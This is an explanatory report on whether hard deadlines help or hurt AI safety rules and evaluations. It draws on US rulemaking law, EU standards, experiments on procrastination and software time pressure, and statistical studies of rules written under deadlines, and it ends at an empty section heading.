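# Do hard deadlines improve or degrade the quality of AI safety rules and evaluations?

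## What counts as a hard deadline, and what counts as quality

A hard deadline is a date set by a law, a court order or a formal commitment for finishing a piece of work, with a consequence for missing it. A date without a consequence is a target. Governments have long used both in environmental, health and financial regulation, and have recently used them for artificial intelligence, telling officials to write safety rules, build tests or finish reviews by a given day. Whether such dates make the rules and tests better or worse is a separate question from whether they speed up the work.

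An average American rulemaking takes one to two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 guide for legislators, while AI developers replace their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) within months. A regulator working at the usual pace may well finish a rule for models that already have successors. But the methods for testing these models are new. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, unveiled its AI Technology Evaluation, which supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, only in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A deadline that makes officials act soon may therefore make them rely on methods that nobody has properly checked, and a poor early method can stay in use after better ones appear because it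 is expensive or slow to replace (lock-in). Waiting also has risks, since people keep using the models in the meantime.

### Three clocks

People who argue about "the deadline" for AI rules are often talking about different dates.

A rulemaking deadline is the date by which an authority must finish writing a rule, standard or guideline. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and a voluntary channel for developers to engage with the government before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). An application date is the date from which companies must comply. The European Union's AI Act has several, and in 2026 the EU moved those for high-risk systems back to late 2027 and 2028.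 A review window is the time allowed for testing or assessing one product. Under the June order, for example, the government may see a covered frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

Different deadlines put pressure on different people. A tight rulemaking deadline limits the time officials have to draft a rule. An application date limits the time companies have to prepare, and they have even less if the drafting runs late but the date doesn't move. A review window limits the time testers have with each new model. Evidence about one kind of deadline therefore applies only partly to another. For instance, postponing an application date gives companies more time to prepare, but it improves the rule only if someone uses the extra months to work on it.

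### Who sets the date, and what follows a miss

In the United States, Congress, the president and the courts all set deadlines for agencies. Mastrodimos (2023) points out in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* that agencies sometimes also write binding deadlines into their own regulations, even though missing one invites a lawsuit. She explains that a deadline can help an agency entrench its policy against the next administration or convince companies that it will enforce the regulation.

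Missing a deadline may have very different consequences depending on who set it, even if the wording is the same. If an agency misses a date in a statute, people harmed by the delay can bring a deadline suit. A court can then order the agency to act and set a new date, though it cannot dictate what the rule should contain. Congress occasionally goes further with a hammer provision, a clause that makes a preset rule take effect automatically if the agency misses the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's guide gives the example of a 1990 law on food labels, which gave the regulator 24 months to finish its rules. If it missed that deadline, the proposed version would become binding as written. Courts generally will not enforce deadlines set by the president, Mastrodimos explains, because the president is not an "agency" under the governing statute and executive orders carry a standard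 disclaimer that they create no enforceable rights. The 60-day deadline in the June 2026 order was therefore legally closer to a target, although officials have other reasons to obey the person who appointed them.

Missing a deadline can also bring softer penalties, such as bad press and damaged careers, which Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* counts among the reasons agencies try to be on time. Even so, agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half, by the count that Mastrodimos cites. "Hard" therefore describes what can happen when a deadline is missed, and is a poor guide to whether the work will be ready.

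### How a rule comes into being

Dudley, who ran the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) under George W. Bush, sets out the stages of American rulemaking. An agency scopes and drafts a rule, and OIRA leads a review of the draft by other agencies. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the text, sends the final draft back to OIRA and publishes the result, which Congress or the courts may still overturn. The comment period typically lasts at least 30 days, and the agency must answer the significant comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). OIRA reviews only rules that count as "significant". For the largest, usually those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, the agency also writes a regulatory impact analysis, which assesses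 the rule's purpose, alternatives, benefits and costs. An agency short of time can try to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, but it needs "good cause". A looming deadline is not enough by itself, though courts have accepted one as good cause where the date was very tight and the statute complicated.

Under European product law, legislators write general requirements (a high-risk AI system must, for example, be appropriately accurate, robust and secure) and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to draft these. Their expert committees, which include many members from industry, work towards consensus. When the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the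 law. A company may choose another route, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements. The weak point is timing, because companies are bound by the date when the law starts to apply, but legislators do not run the bodies that draft the standards. The date can therefore arrive before the text that explains how to comply.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers choose tasks, set the conditions (the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts), run the model and score its output. All of these choices affect the score. A model with a code editor and ten tries will usually solve more tasks than the same model with no tools and one try. A finding that a model "cannot" do something dangerous therefore means only that it did not do it under the conditions tested.

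In red-teaming, people or programs look for a model's failures and dangerous uses, and change their approach as they learn. The result is a set of failures, sometimes with a judgement of how easy they were to find. If a red team finds nothing, the reader needs to know how long and how hard it looked. So a short review window probably affects red-teaming more than it affects a fixed set of questions, which a tester can run in an afternoon if it already exists.

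In incident reporting, a developer or a company that uses a model tells an authority about a harmful event or near miss, usually within a set time. The main difficulty is defining an incident. If the definition is too broad, the authority receives too many trivial reports, and if it is too narrow, companies can leave out early signs of a serious problem. A regulator who must publish the reporting form by a certain date is also deciding what the authority will know about for years afterwards.

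### Four measures of quality

Judging whether a deadline degraded a rule requires a measure of quality. At least four are relevant, and the same rule can score well on one and poorly on another.

The most convenient measure of a rule's quality is a score for the analysis behind it. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, graded the analyses for 130 major US rules proposed between 2008 and 2013. According to Ellig (2016), *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, two trained readers reviewed each proposal and its analysis and gave up to five points on each of several criteria, including how well the agency had shown that a problem existed, compared alternatives, and estimated benefits and costs. The average was 10.7 points out of 20. Ellig notes that the scores measure the quality of the analysis, not whether the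 rule is a good idea, and the readers did not check the underlying science. A good analysis also may not influence the agency's decisions. For 77 of the 130 rules, the agency did not explain how any part of the analysis had affected what it decided.

The graders also read only *proposed* rules, so the sample excludes any rule that an agency issued without a proposal. Interim final rules are issued this way, and Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell report in *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008) that deadlines tend to go with them. Scores of this kind may therefore miss some of the most hurried work.

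Survival in court is a tougher test in one respect, because an opponent with money at stake looks for flaws. But judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and satisfactorily explained how the facts support its choice, not whether the rule will make anyone safer, and they see only the rules that somebody challenges. They can also strike down a rule for a procedural error that has little to do with its substance. If judges are more lenient when an agency was racing a deadline, surviving review would overstate the quality of hurried rules. Gersen and O'Connell wrote that some courts do relax their review of substance in such cases. Wu searched federal appellate decisions up to March 2024 and found that only two out of 103 suggested any such leniency, so the distortion looks small, at least in formal doctrine.

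Neither yardstick is much use for a document that outsiders cannot read, because they can tell that it exists but cannot judge its quality. The White House, for example, finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Most people care mainly about safety outcomes: fewer poisonings, fewer crashes, fewer AI systems used to break into hospitals. Outcomes take years to appear, other things change in the meantime, and for rare disasters, a decade without one is weak evidence that a rule worked. Agencies also seldom plan to measure outcomes. Ellig reports that of the 108 rules the Mercatus readers graded on this point, only one came with a reasonably complete plan for checking its results later. With AI, the model in use when the harm occurs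 may also be several generations removed from the one the rule's drafters had in mind.

The last measure of quality, which matters more for tests and reporting methods than for ordinary rules, is whether the method measures what its makers claim and whether people can go on using it. A method can fail on either count and still produce respectable-looking numbers. When the US Department of Agriculture wrote a rule on inspecting catfish plants, its analysts forecast that inspection would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish because, Ellig explains, they had assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do. An AI test can go wrong in a similar way if it uses a biology quiz to measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A valid test may also stop being useful, either because developers train a model on its published questions, deliberately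 or not, or because models improve until they all get full marks. Exclusive data such as NIST's presumably helps with the first problem but does nothing about the second. Even when a test is valid and durable, officials can attach it to a badly chosen threshold or ignore the result.

For AI rules, this last measure deserves more weight than it gets in the older literature on deadlines, where researchers mostly had analysis scores and court records to work with. It is also the measure most directly relevant to lock-in.

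### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing rules that have deadlines with rules that don't could mislead, because legislators don't assign deadlines at random. They put them on the more important rules, and most of the deadlines fall on a handful of agencies, as Gersen and O'Connell found. If the rules with deadlines turn out worse, the reason may be that they were harder to write.

*Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010), a small study, shows how differences between types of rules can look like an effect of deadlines. It used an earlier, 60-point version of the Mercatus scoring on 45 major rules from 2008. The twelve with statutory deadlines averaged 22 points and the other 33 averaged 29. But most of the twelve were "transfer" rules, which settle how the government spends or collects money, such as the yearly update of what Medicare, the public health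 insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals. Agencies write thin analyses for transfer rules whether or not they are in a hurry. Once McLaughlin and Ellig accounted for the type of rule, those with deadlines scored about one point higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

With only 45 rules, the margin of error is too wide to show that deadlines are harmless. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of nearly six. The data also don't show that deadlines improve quality. The three rules with court-ordered deadlines averaged 34 points, well above the rest, but three rules are too few to support that conclusion, and most of their advantage disappears after accounting for the type of rule.

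Politics also complicates the comparison. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath (2019) found that Congress imposes more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that agencies finish rules faster in those periods regardless of deadlines. They also found that deadlines added to the speed, but politics explains part of the apparent effect. Even among rules with deadlines, those finished on time are unlikely to be a fair sample, since agencies are more likely to meet the deadline when a rule is easy and uncontroversial.

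Some agencies publish an early call for information before they propose a rule, and those rules take longer. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that the early call might cause the delay, or might just be a sign that the rule was complicated or contentious to begin with.

Better evidence comes from cases where similar people did the same job with different amounts of time, or from records of what officials cut when time ran short. There are few such cases for AI so far. Governments have tended to set short deadlines for the subjects that frighten them most, where testing is often least developed. If a cyber benchmark built in 60 days turns out to be poor, the deadline may be the reason, or it may be that nobody could have built a good one even in a year.

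## Why a deadline could help or harm: theory and experiments

Gersen and O'Connell's theory of deadlines starts from the problem that a legislature often wants a safety rule but doesn't know what it should require. Legislators give the job to an agency because its staff know more about the subject, and writing the rule's content into the statute would waste that knowledge. Legislators can still control the procedure the agency follows and the date by which it must finish. Judges are in a similar position, since they can order an agency to act but can rarely dictate what it decides.

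The theory treats Congress as a principal, the agency as its agent and the court as a monitor. The principal wants a policy close to its own preferences, while the agent may want a different policy or none. Delay suits a reluctant agency because the old policy stays in place and nobody has to defend a refusal. A deadline that a court can enforce makes delay harder. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) defines the principal more narrowly, as the coalition of legislators that passed the statute. That coalition may lose its majority long before the agency finishes the rule, but the deadline still binds the agency.

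This case for deadlines applies when an agency could write a decent rule but hasn't, either because it is reluctant or because other work keeps coming first. It is much weaker if the agency is late because nobody knows how to write the rule. For example, a statute can require an agency to produce a test by June of whether AI models help people make weapons, but the deadline wouldn't make the test valid.

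### What officials give up to meet the date

An agency has a limited number of lawyers, economists and engineers, so one effect of a deadline is to move them from work without a deadline to work with one, as Gersen and O'Connell point out. This helps if Congress set deadlines for the most important tasks. But the work that loses staff may matter more, such as enforcing an existing rule or doing the research that would improve the next one.

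A deadline may also lead an agency to cut consultation, since inviting and answering comments takes months. Where courts accept a deadline as a reason to skip this stage, an agency that dislikes outside criticism may even welcome one. Gersen and O'Connell therefore list lower-quality decisions and worse procedures among the likely side effects of deadlines, and in their own data deadlines sped up agency action only modestly.

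The third drawback is that officials decide before they have learned as much as they could. This may be the largest of the three drawbacks when a technology is changing quickly, though it may hardly matter for a settled subject.

### Most power, least knowledge

The economic historian Paul David made a related argument about technical standards in 1987. Early on, few manufacturers and users have committed to any version of a technology, so a public authority can steer it easily. Later the authority knows which version is better, but by then people have bought equipment, trained staff and signed contracts around the one that spread first. David called such authorities "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology when they know the least about it.

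An authority that waits until it understands the technology may find that it can no longer change much, which is an argument for a deadline. But a deadline that makes it act early may commit everyone to a bad method. Which risk is worse depends largely on how hard it is to change the early decision later.

### A worked calculation

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a problem causes 100 units of harm a year for ten years. With a deadline, an agency takes six months to issue a rule that removes 40% of the harm. Without one, it takes two years to issue a rule that removes 70%.

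If nobody revises either rule, the early one saves 40 a year for nine and a half years, or 380. The late one saves 70 a year for eight years, or 560, which is 180 more even though it starts eighteen months later. If the agency instead issues the early rule and upgrades it to 70% at year two, the total is 620, with 60 saved in the eighteen months before the upgrade and 560 after it.

The date of the upgrade decides the matter. The early rule builds up a lead of 60 by year two, and from then on it falls behind by 30 a year, the difference between 70 and 40. The lead is gone after two more years. Early issue therefore wins only if the upgrade comes before year four. (For an upgrade at year *t*, from year two onwards, the total saving is 680 − 30*t*, which equals 560 when *t* is 4.)

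In practice an agency can't be certain that it will revise. If the upgrade either arrives at year two or never comes, the early rule has the better expected result only when the chance of the upgrade is above 75%. That is a hard condition to meet for an agency whose staff will have other deadlines by then.

These figures assume that a method keeps working as well as it did on its first day, which is doubtful for tests of AI models. Suppose instead that, as models change, every method removes ten percentage points less each year after it is issued, until it removes nothing. An upgrade starts at 70%, because its drafters can design it for the models in use at the time.

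| | Methods keep their value | Methods lose ten points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule, never revised | 380 | 80 |
| Late rule, never revised | 560 | 245 |
| Early rule, upgraded at year two | 620 | 294 |
| Early issue beats the unrevised late rule if the upgrade comes before | year four | year seven |

The faster a method goes stale, the less the date of the first rule matters compared with how often the agency revises it. With decay, an agency that acts early has until year seven to upgrade its rule and still do better than the late rule, but only because the late rule also decays, and an upgrade at almost any time beats never revising. If the agency issues the late rule and refreshes it once, at year six, it saves 400, more than the early rule can save with a single upgrade at any date. The head start is worth about 49 and the extra revision 155.

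The calculation also treats the harm as steady and leaves out the possibility that a bad rule is worse than none, which could happen if a poor test convinced people that a dangerous model was safe. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines the same trade-off in climate policy, where waiting can be best if knowledge arrives fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. It reports that most empirical studies find that irreversible damage favours acting soon. An AI regulator has to consider both that the harm may be permanent and that the rule may be hard to undo.

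Waiting also helps only if someone learns from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning that comes from using a technology more widely from learning that comes with time. In their model, when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants, the best worst-case guarantee comes from capping how fast the company may scale up and adjusting the cap as knowledge arrives. Such a cap slows the company but doesn't change the regulator's timetable, so it could in principle allow time for a better rule without leaving the public unprotected.

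### Do people work better to a deadline?

The calculation simply assumed that a deadline yields an earlier and weaker result. Experiments on procrastination ask whether it does.

The most famous experiments support deadlines. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) studied 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One section was given evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other chose their own at the start, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They could have put all three deadlines at the end of the course, but only 27% did. The section with imposed deadlines earned higher grades, 88.76 against 85.67, and also did better on a final project. Most of the gap disappeared when that section was compared only with students who had chosen evenly spaced deadlines, so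 the spacing seems to have mattered more than who imposed it.

Because whole sections rather than individual students had received the two treatments, Ariely and Wertenbroch ran a better-controlled experiment. They randomly divided 60 students into three groups and paid them to proofread three texts, each with 100 planted errors. Students earned 10 cents per error found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. One group had weekly deadlines, one chose its own deadlines, and one had a single deadline after three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and were the least late, while those with the single deadline did worst on both measures. The weekly group also reported spending 84 minutes proofreading, compared with about 51 in the single-deadline group.

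Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants and preregistered methods in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*. Deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, lateness or pay. Many participants never submitted their work, whereas the original paper mentions no dropouts. The replication was not exact, because the original instructions no longer existed and the new version ran on computers with doubled pay. But a nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given virtually the same results. At the least, the 2002 effect is not robust to small changes in procedure.

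The earlier *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) used hard deadlines, after which work earned nothing. Students had two weeks to alphabetise three long lists of nonsense words, for $15 a list. Those with only the final deadline completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with imposed intermediate deadlines and 36.8% for those who could choose their own. The difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant. Students with intermediate deadlines started sooner, but closer to the deadline they faced. Those who started within hours of a deadline finished less than half the time, while those who started at least a week ahead finished about 70% of the time or more.

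In the theory behind this experiment, a task takes more effort on some days than on others, so a sensible person waits for an easy day to do it. A deadline can only hurt this person, because it rules out later days that might have been easier. But a deadline can help someone with "present bias", who counts a future reward at only a fraction, β, of its proper value and so keeps putting off work that is already worth doing. Bisin and Hyndman estimated β at 0.23 for students with a single list, which is a severe bias, and at 1.00 for students with three, which means no bias. When they looked at first attempts instead of completed work, the single-list estimate rose above 0.6. Much of the apparent procrastination was overconfidence. Students in the three-list groups had put their chances of finishing everything at 83% to 90%.

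That last finding may be the most useful in the literature for safety rules. If officials are late because they underestimated a hard job, a deadline does not solve the problem, and it may leave them no time to recover when the first attempt fails.

### Schedule pressure and software defects

Writing software is closer to regulatory work than proofreading is, because it takes a team months and its members can skip quality checks without anyone noticing at once. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among the quantitative studies that measured outcomes, seven found faster or more efficient work under time pressure, two found that moderate pressure helped and heavy pressure hurt, and two found less efficient work. Nine found lower quality and three found higher. The tally counts the direction of each result whether or not it was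 statistically significant, so the evidence for lower quality is weaker than nine to three suggests, though two of the three improvements were practically zero.

The review also reports that hurried developers drop code reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey of 226 people from software companies, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing code. Staff at one telecommunications company blamed time pressure for 40% of all defects. They blamed it for 70% of defects in which the algorithm was wrong or inefficient, but for only 17% of those in which a required function was missing or wrong. So under pressure, people delivered most of the required functions but made mistakes in the harder reasoning behind them. A safety rule written in a hurry could likewise include every required chapter but set a threshold badly.

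Time pressure harms some kinds of work more than others. In an experiment with 130 students, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, compared people who had two hours to find faults in a program with people who had no time limit. Five time-limited testers, working ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one tester without a limit who worked 9.9 hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen explain that findings add up because different people notice different faults. Designing a single feature is different because a group's result depends on its best idea. By this reasoning, an agency with a short review window could make up for some of the lost time in red-teaming by hiring more testers, as long as somebody sorts out the duplicates and false alarms. Extra people would help much less with deciding what counts as a dangerous capability.

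Results from real projects are more mixed than those from experiments. In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) followed eight open-source projects through 371 scheduled releases and measured "technical debt", the estimated time needed to repair flaws in the code. This debt clearly rose as release dates approached in only half the projects, and they found no evidence that the dates caused the rise. In Home Assistant, a home-automation project, reports of new problems jumped just after 85% of the release dates, though this may be because more people were then using the new version.

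Edbert and colleagues describe a model by Austin in which people take *fewer* shortcuts when unrealistic deadlines are more common. A plausible reason is that people feel little shame about missing a deadline when everyone else misses theirs. Basten and colleagues later tested the model in two experiments. Delay is a chronic problem at American agencies, as Mastrodimos notes, so their officials may feel less pressure to cut corners than the wording of the statutes suggests.

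### From people to agencies

The experiments on individuals apply only loosely to agencies. Present bias is a trait of a person, but an agency may be late because its head opposes the rule, the White House is holding the draft, or the necessary research doesn't exist. Participants also knew what counted as success. Proofreaders were looking for planted errors, but the drafters of an AI evaluation must first decide what counts as an error. The experiments are therefore fair evidence that deadlines don't reliably improve work, but they are a poor guide to how much a given deadline will damage a given rule.

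The software studies transfer better, but a software team can often repair a bad release within days. An agency usually has to go through rulemaking again, so it may need far more time and effort to correct the same shortcut.

Experience probably matters too. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which time pressure improved the performance of professional accountants but worsened that of students. In one software experiment, though, both experienced and inexperienced people improved, and the inexperienced improved more. If the accounting result applies better here, an office that has reviewed drugs for decades should handle a deadline better than one that began testing AI models last year. In another experiment in the review, people choosing software gathered information most thoroughly when they were short of time and also had to write down their reasons. That somewhat supports keeping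 the duty to explain a rule even when the schedule is tight.

### Predictions for the record

If these arguments are right, records of real rules and reviews should bear out several predictions.

1. Deadlines should do most good where officials already knew how to do the job and were putting it off. Where the method did not exist, agencies should either miss the date or produce something thin.
2. The damage should appear in the steps that are easiest to skip, such as public comment and checking that a test measures what it should. Formal completeness should hold up better.
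3. Work without a date should slow down when nearby work acquires one.
4. Flaws should come to light soon after the date, so decisions made just before a deadline should need more corrections, warnings and withdrawals than decisions made at other times.
5. Rules issued early should beat later ones only where somebody revised them within a few years. If agencies mostly leave early rules alone, the case for haste has to rest on harms so fast or so permanent that even a weak rule was worth having at once.

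## Statistical studies of US rules written under deadlines

Twice a year, US agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda and note whether a statute or court has set a deadline for each. Researchers have used these entries to compare thousands of rulemakings with and without deadlines. Others have graded the analyses that agencies wrote for the largest rules. There is fairly good evidence that deadlines speed rules up a little, but the evidence that they make the analysis worse is weaker than it first appears.

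### Do deadlines produce speed?

Gersen and O'Connell used Unified Agenda entries from April 1983 to October 2003. About 8% of the rulemakings had a statutory deadline and 1% had a court-ordered one, according to McLaughlin and Ellig's (2011) summary in *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* Significant rules took an average of 427 days with a deadline and 528 without one.

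The 101-day gap is a reduction of about a fifth, but some of it may come from omitted steps rather than faster work, because significant rules with deadlines also went through fewer comment periods. However, if Congress gives deadlines to the harder rules even within the "significant" group, the raw gap understates how much the deadlines sped up rulemaking.

Agencies can miss many deadlines even if deadlines modestly speed up their work. Atherley counted more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014 in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a 2015 study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He found 4,320 deadlines but had good enough records to judge only 2,684, of which agencies met 47.4%. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines set by courts. His definition of success is generous, because he assumed that an agency was on time when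 the records gave only a month, and he counted an interim final rule as meeting a deadline for a final one. Agencies therefore presumably met some deadlines by skipping public comment.

Agencies met more than 70% of the 188 deadlines that fell in 2000 but fewer than 35% of the 180 that fell in 2011, so the number of deadlines can't explain the difference. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which gave agencies hundreds of new and complicated rules to write at once. That fits the idea that deadlines work poorly when officials don't yet know how to do the job. But 2000 was also the last full year of Bill Clinton's presidency, when officials had other reasons to finish.

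Congress is partly to blame for the missed deadlines. Atherley notes that Congress often demands action within two years, although agencies typically need one to two years just to finalise a rule they have already proposed. Complex proposals can take years to prepare before that stage.

*Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2014) examines federal rules proposed over a ten-year period. When a proposed rule had a statutory deadline, the agency was more likely to announce a target date for finishing it, and more likely to finish it. But those target dates were less accurate than the ones for other rules, because the agencies overran them. The study measures delay against the agency's own target date. A rule can therefore count as late and still arrive sooner than it would have without a deadline, so the result doesn't contradict Gersen and O'Connell's.

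The overruns may reflect the same overconfidence that Bisin and Hyndman found in their students. Officials may also have avoided announcing realistic dates because a date after the statutory deadline would have amounted to a plan to break the law.

### Which rules slip

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management problem. An agency head has to decide which of the rules with statutory dates to write first. In their theory, the choice depends on whether a rule is politically feasible and whether the agency has the capacity to write it. A rule that does badly on these counts may come out late or never. They tested the theory on every rule with a statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda between 1995 and 2012.

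Bednar (2025) separately supports the point about capacity, having found that low-capacity agencies were less likely than high-capacity ones to complete their rulemakings, even after accounting for how much the president controlled the agency and wanted the rule. Presidents struggled to get their agendas through low-capacity agencies, including those they controlled.

Setting a deadline doesn't give an agency the staff or expertise to meet it. Among the agencies with the most deadlines in Atherley's data, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met the largest share, 64.5%, while the Departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40%. The EPA has decades of practice at writing rules under statutory deadlines. If the pattern carries over, a new office writing its first rules on AI would be less likely to meet the same deadline.

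### How the Report Card scores an analysis

Most of the statistics on quality come from scores in the Mercatus Center's Regulatory Report Card. The 60-point version for 2008 had twelve criteria. Four covered how easily the public could find the documents online, check the data and models, and follow the text. Four covered substance, such as whether the agency had shown that the rule would produce the promised results. The last four covered whether the agency had used the analysis in its decisions or planned to check the rule's effects later. Each criterion was scored from zero, for no relevant content, to five, for a reasonably complete treatment with at least one example of best practice.

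The readers' criteria follow the government's own guidance to agencies. But a rule can lose points because its spreadsheets are hard to find, which has little to do with whether it will protect people.

McLaughlin and Ellig took their scores from their own earlier assessment of 45 rules proposed in 2008. A breakdown by type of rule shows why the seven-point gap between rules with and without statutory deadlines is misleading. (They did not publish the averages for transfer rules by deadline, but these follow from the averages they did publish.)

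| Average score out of 60 | With a statutory deadline | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 22.1 (12 rules) | 29.2 (33 rules) |
| Prescriptive rules, which order or forbid something | 34.7 (3 rules) | 32.2 (27 rules) |
| Transfer rules | about 18 (9 rules) | about 16 (6 rules) |

The rules with deadlines scored lower overall only because nine of the twelve were transfer rules, which on average scored about 47% below prescriptive rules. Within each type, the rules with deadlines scored slightly higher. The two best analyses of the year, on fuel economy for cars and on lead in the air, were both written under legal deadlines. Congress set the deadline for the fuel economy rule, and a court set the one for the lead rule.

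AI safety rules would mostly be prescriptive, since they would tell developers to test, report or refrain from doing something. The table's row for prescriptive rules includes only three with deadlines, on fuel economy, railway tank cars and refuges in coal mines, which is too few to establish much about the effect of deadlines.

### Time for a second reader

A deadline might also weaken the analysis by limiting OIRA's review, the main check on a draft before the public sees it. OIRA normally has up to 90 days, and a very short deadline cuts into that time. Even a distant deadline weakens OIRA's strongest threat, which is to send the rule back, because the agency is legally bound to issue a rule.

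In the 2008 data, OIRA spent an average of 38 days on rules with statutory deadlines and 62 days on the others. The difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the type of rule may again explain much of it, since OIRA spent an average of 35 days on transfer rules and 66 on prescriptive rules. Former OIRA officials told McLaughlin and Ellig that transfer rules were reviewed mostly by budget analysts, who were mainly concerned with the effect on the federal budget.

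Rules with longer reviews tended to have better scores, but McLaughlin and Ellig admit that review time is a crude measure. A draft may sit unread for a month, and OIRA often comments informally before the official review begins, so some long and technical rules had an official review of less than a day.

Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, avoided the problem with transfer rules by excluding them. They studied the 71 major prescriptive rules that cleared OIRA from 2008 to 2010. Scores were higher when OIRA's review was longer and when the agency issued a notice asking for public comment before the proposal, consulted state governments or used advisory committees. Scores were lower when OIRA had a temporary head.

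All of the helpful steps take time, so a tight deadline may lead agencies to skip them. However, agencies that held public meetings with interested parties before proposing a rule produced weaker analyses. Ellig and Fike had suggested reasons to expect this. Interest groups may strike a deal at the meeting that makes the analysis irrelevant, or officials may not write down what everyone there has already heard. So a deadline that leaves no time for an advisory committee probably harms the analysis more than one that leaves no time for a public meeting.

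In *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, Porat, a master's student at George Washington University, compared 47 major EPA rules with court-ordered deadlines to 25 with statutory deadlines. All 72 rules reached OIRA between 1995 and 2011. This design avoids some of the problems with comparing rules from different agencies, or rules with deadlines to rules without them.

OIRA reviewed the final versions of the court-ordered rules for 30 days on average, compared with 53 for the others. The court-ordered rules also took less time from proposal to publication (506 days compared with 814) and were shorter (71 pages compared with 89), but Porat found neither difference statistically significant. None of these figures measures quality. Extra pages may be padding, and an agency that has already lost a lawsuit over delay may have done much of the work before the judge set a date.

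The shorter review might still matter. Porat cites Art Fraas, who spent decades at OIRA and recalled that rules with court deadlines tended to be more complicated than other rules. In his account, reviewers short of time concentrated on the "big-picture" issues, so serious problems in the details were more likely to get through. This is one official's recollection, but it matches the software studies, where hurried teams delivered the required functions and made their mistakes in the harder reasoning.

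### Rules issued without a proposal

*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts the interim final rules that the Report Card misses. In the twelve years to January 2025, agencies published 1,177 major rules and issued 116 of them, about one in ten, as interim final rules without a prior proposal.

For 82 of the 116 rules, the agency claimed "good cause" to skip the usual notice and comment, which the law allows when these would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an earlier study, GAO found that agencies generally used "impracticable" for rules with statutory deadlines or other time limits. Agencies often cite several grounds at once, so it is unclear how many of the 82 were due to a deadline. Many were due to the pandemic. In other years, agencies issued between two and ten major rules without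 a proposal.

Agencies that skip the proposal can still take account of public comments. They asked for comments after publication on 99% of the interim final rules, and GAO's earlier study found that they frequently amended or finalised such rules in response. But by then the rule is usually in force and companies may have spent money on complying, so it is harder to change than it would have been at the drafting stage. Agencies were less consistent about economic analysis. They reported economic effects for only 66% of the rules that GAO reviewed (including twelve "direct final" rules, which are issued under a procedure for uncontroversial matters), and were less likely to do so for rules about the pandemic.

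In *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, Ellig and Conover (2014) scored the analysis behind two batches of hurried rules, the interim final rules on homeland security under George W. Bush and those implementing the Affordable Care Act under Barack Obama. Both batches had significantly weaker analysis than other major rules. Because each batch came from a different party's administration, the result is harder to attribute to one administration's attitude to economics.

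Their explanation matters more for deadlines than the gap does. They attribute the weak analysis to the combination of very tight statutory deadlines and the president's strong interest in the policy. A plausible reason is that the deadline leaves officials less time to do the analysis, while the president's interest gives them less reason to do it, since nobody is going to change the decision. If that is right, a short deadline might do little harm to an obscure technical standard but a lot to a president's flagship AI rule. But the two batches were also emergency programmes of a kind, and other features of such programmes could be responsible.

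### The last months of a presidency

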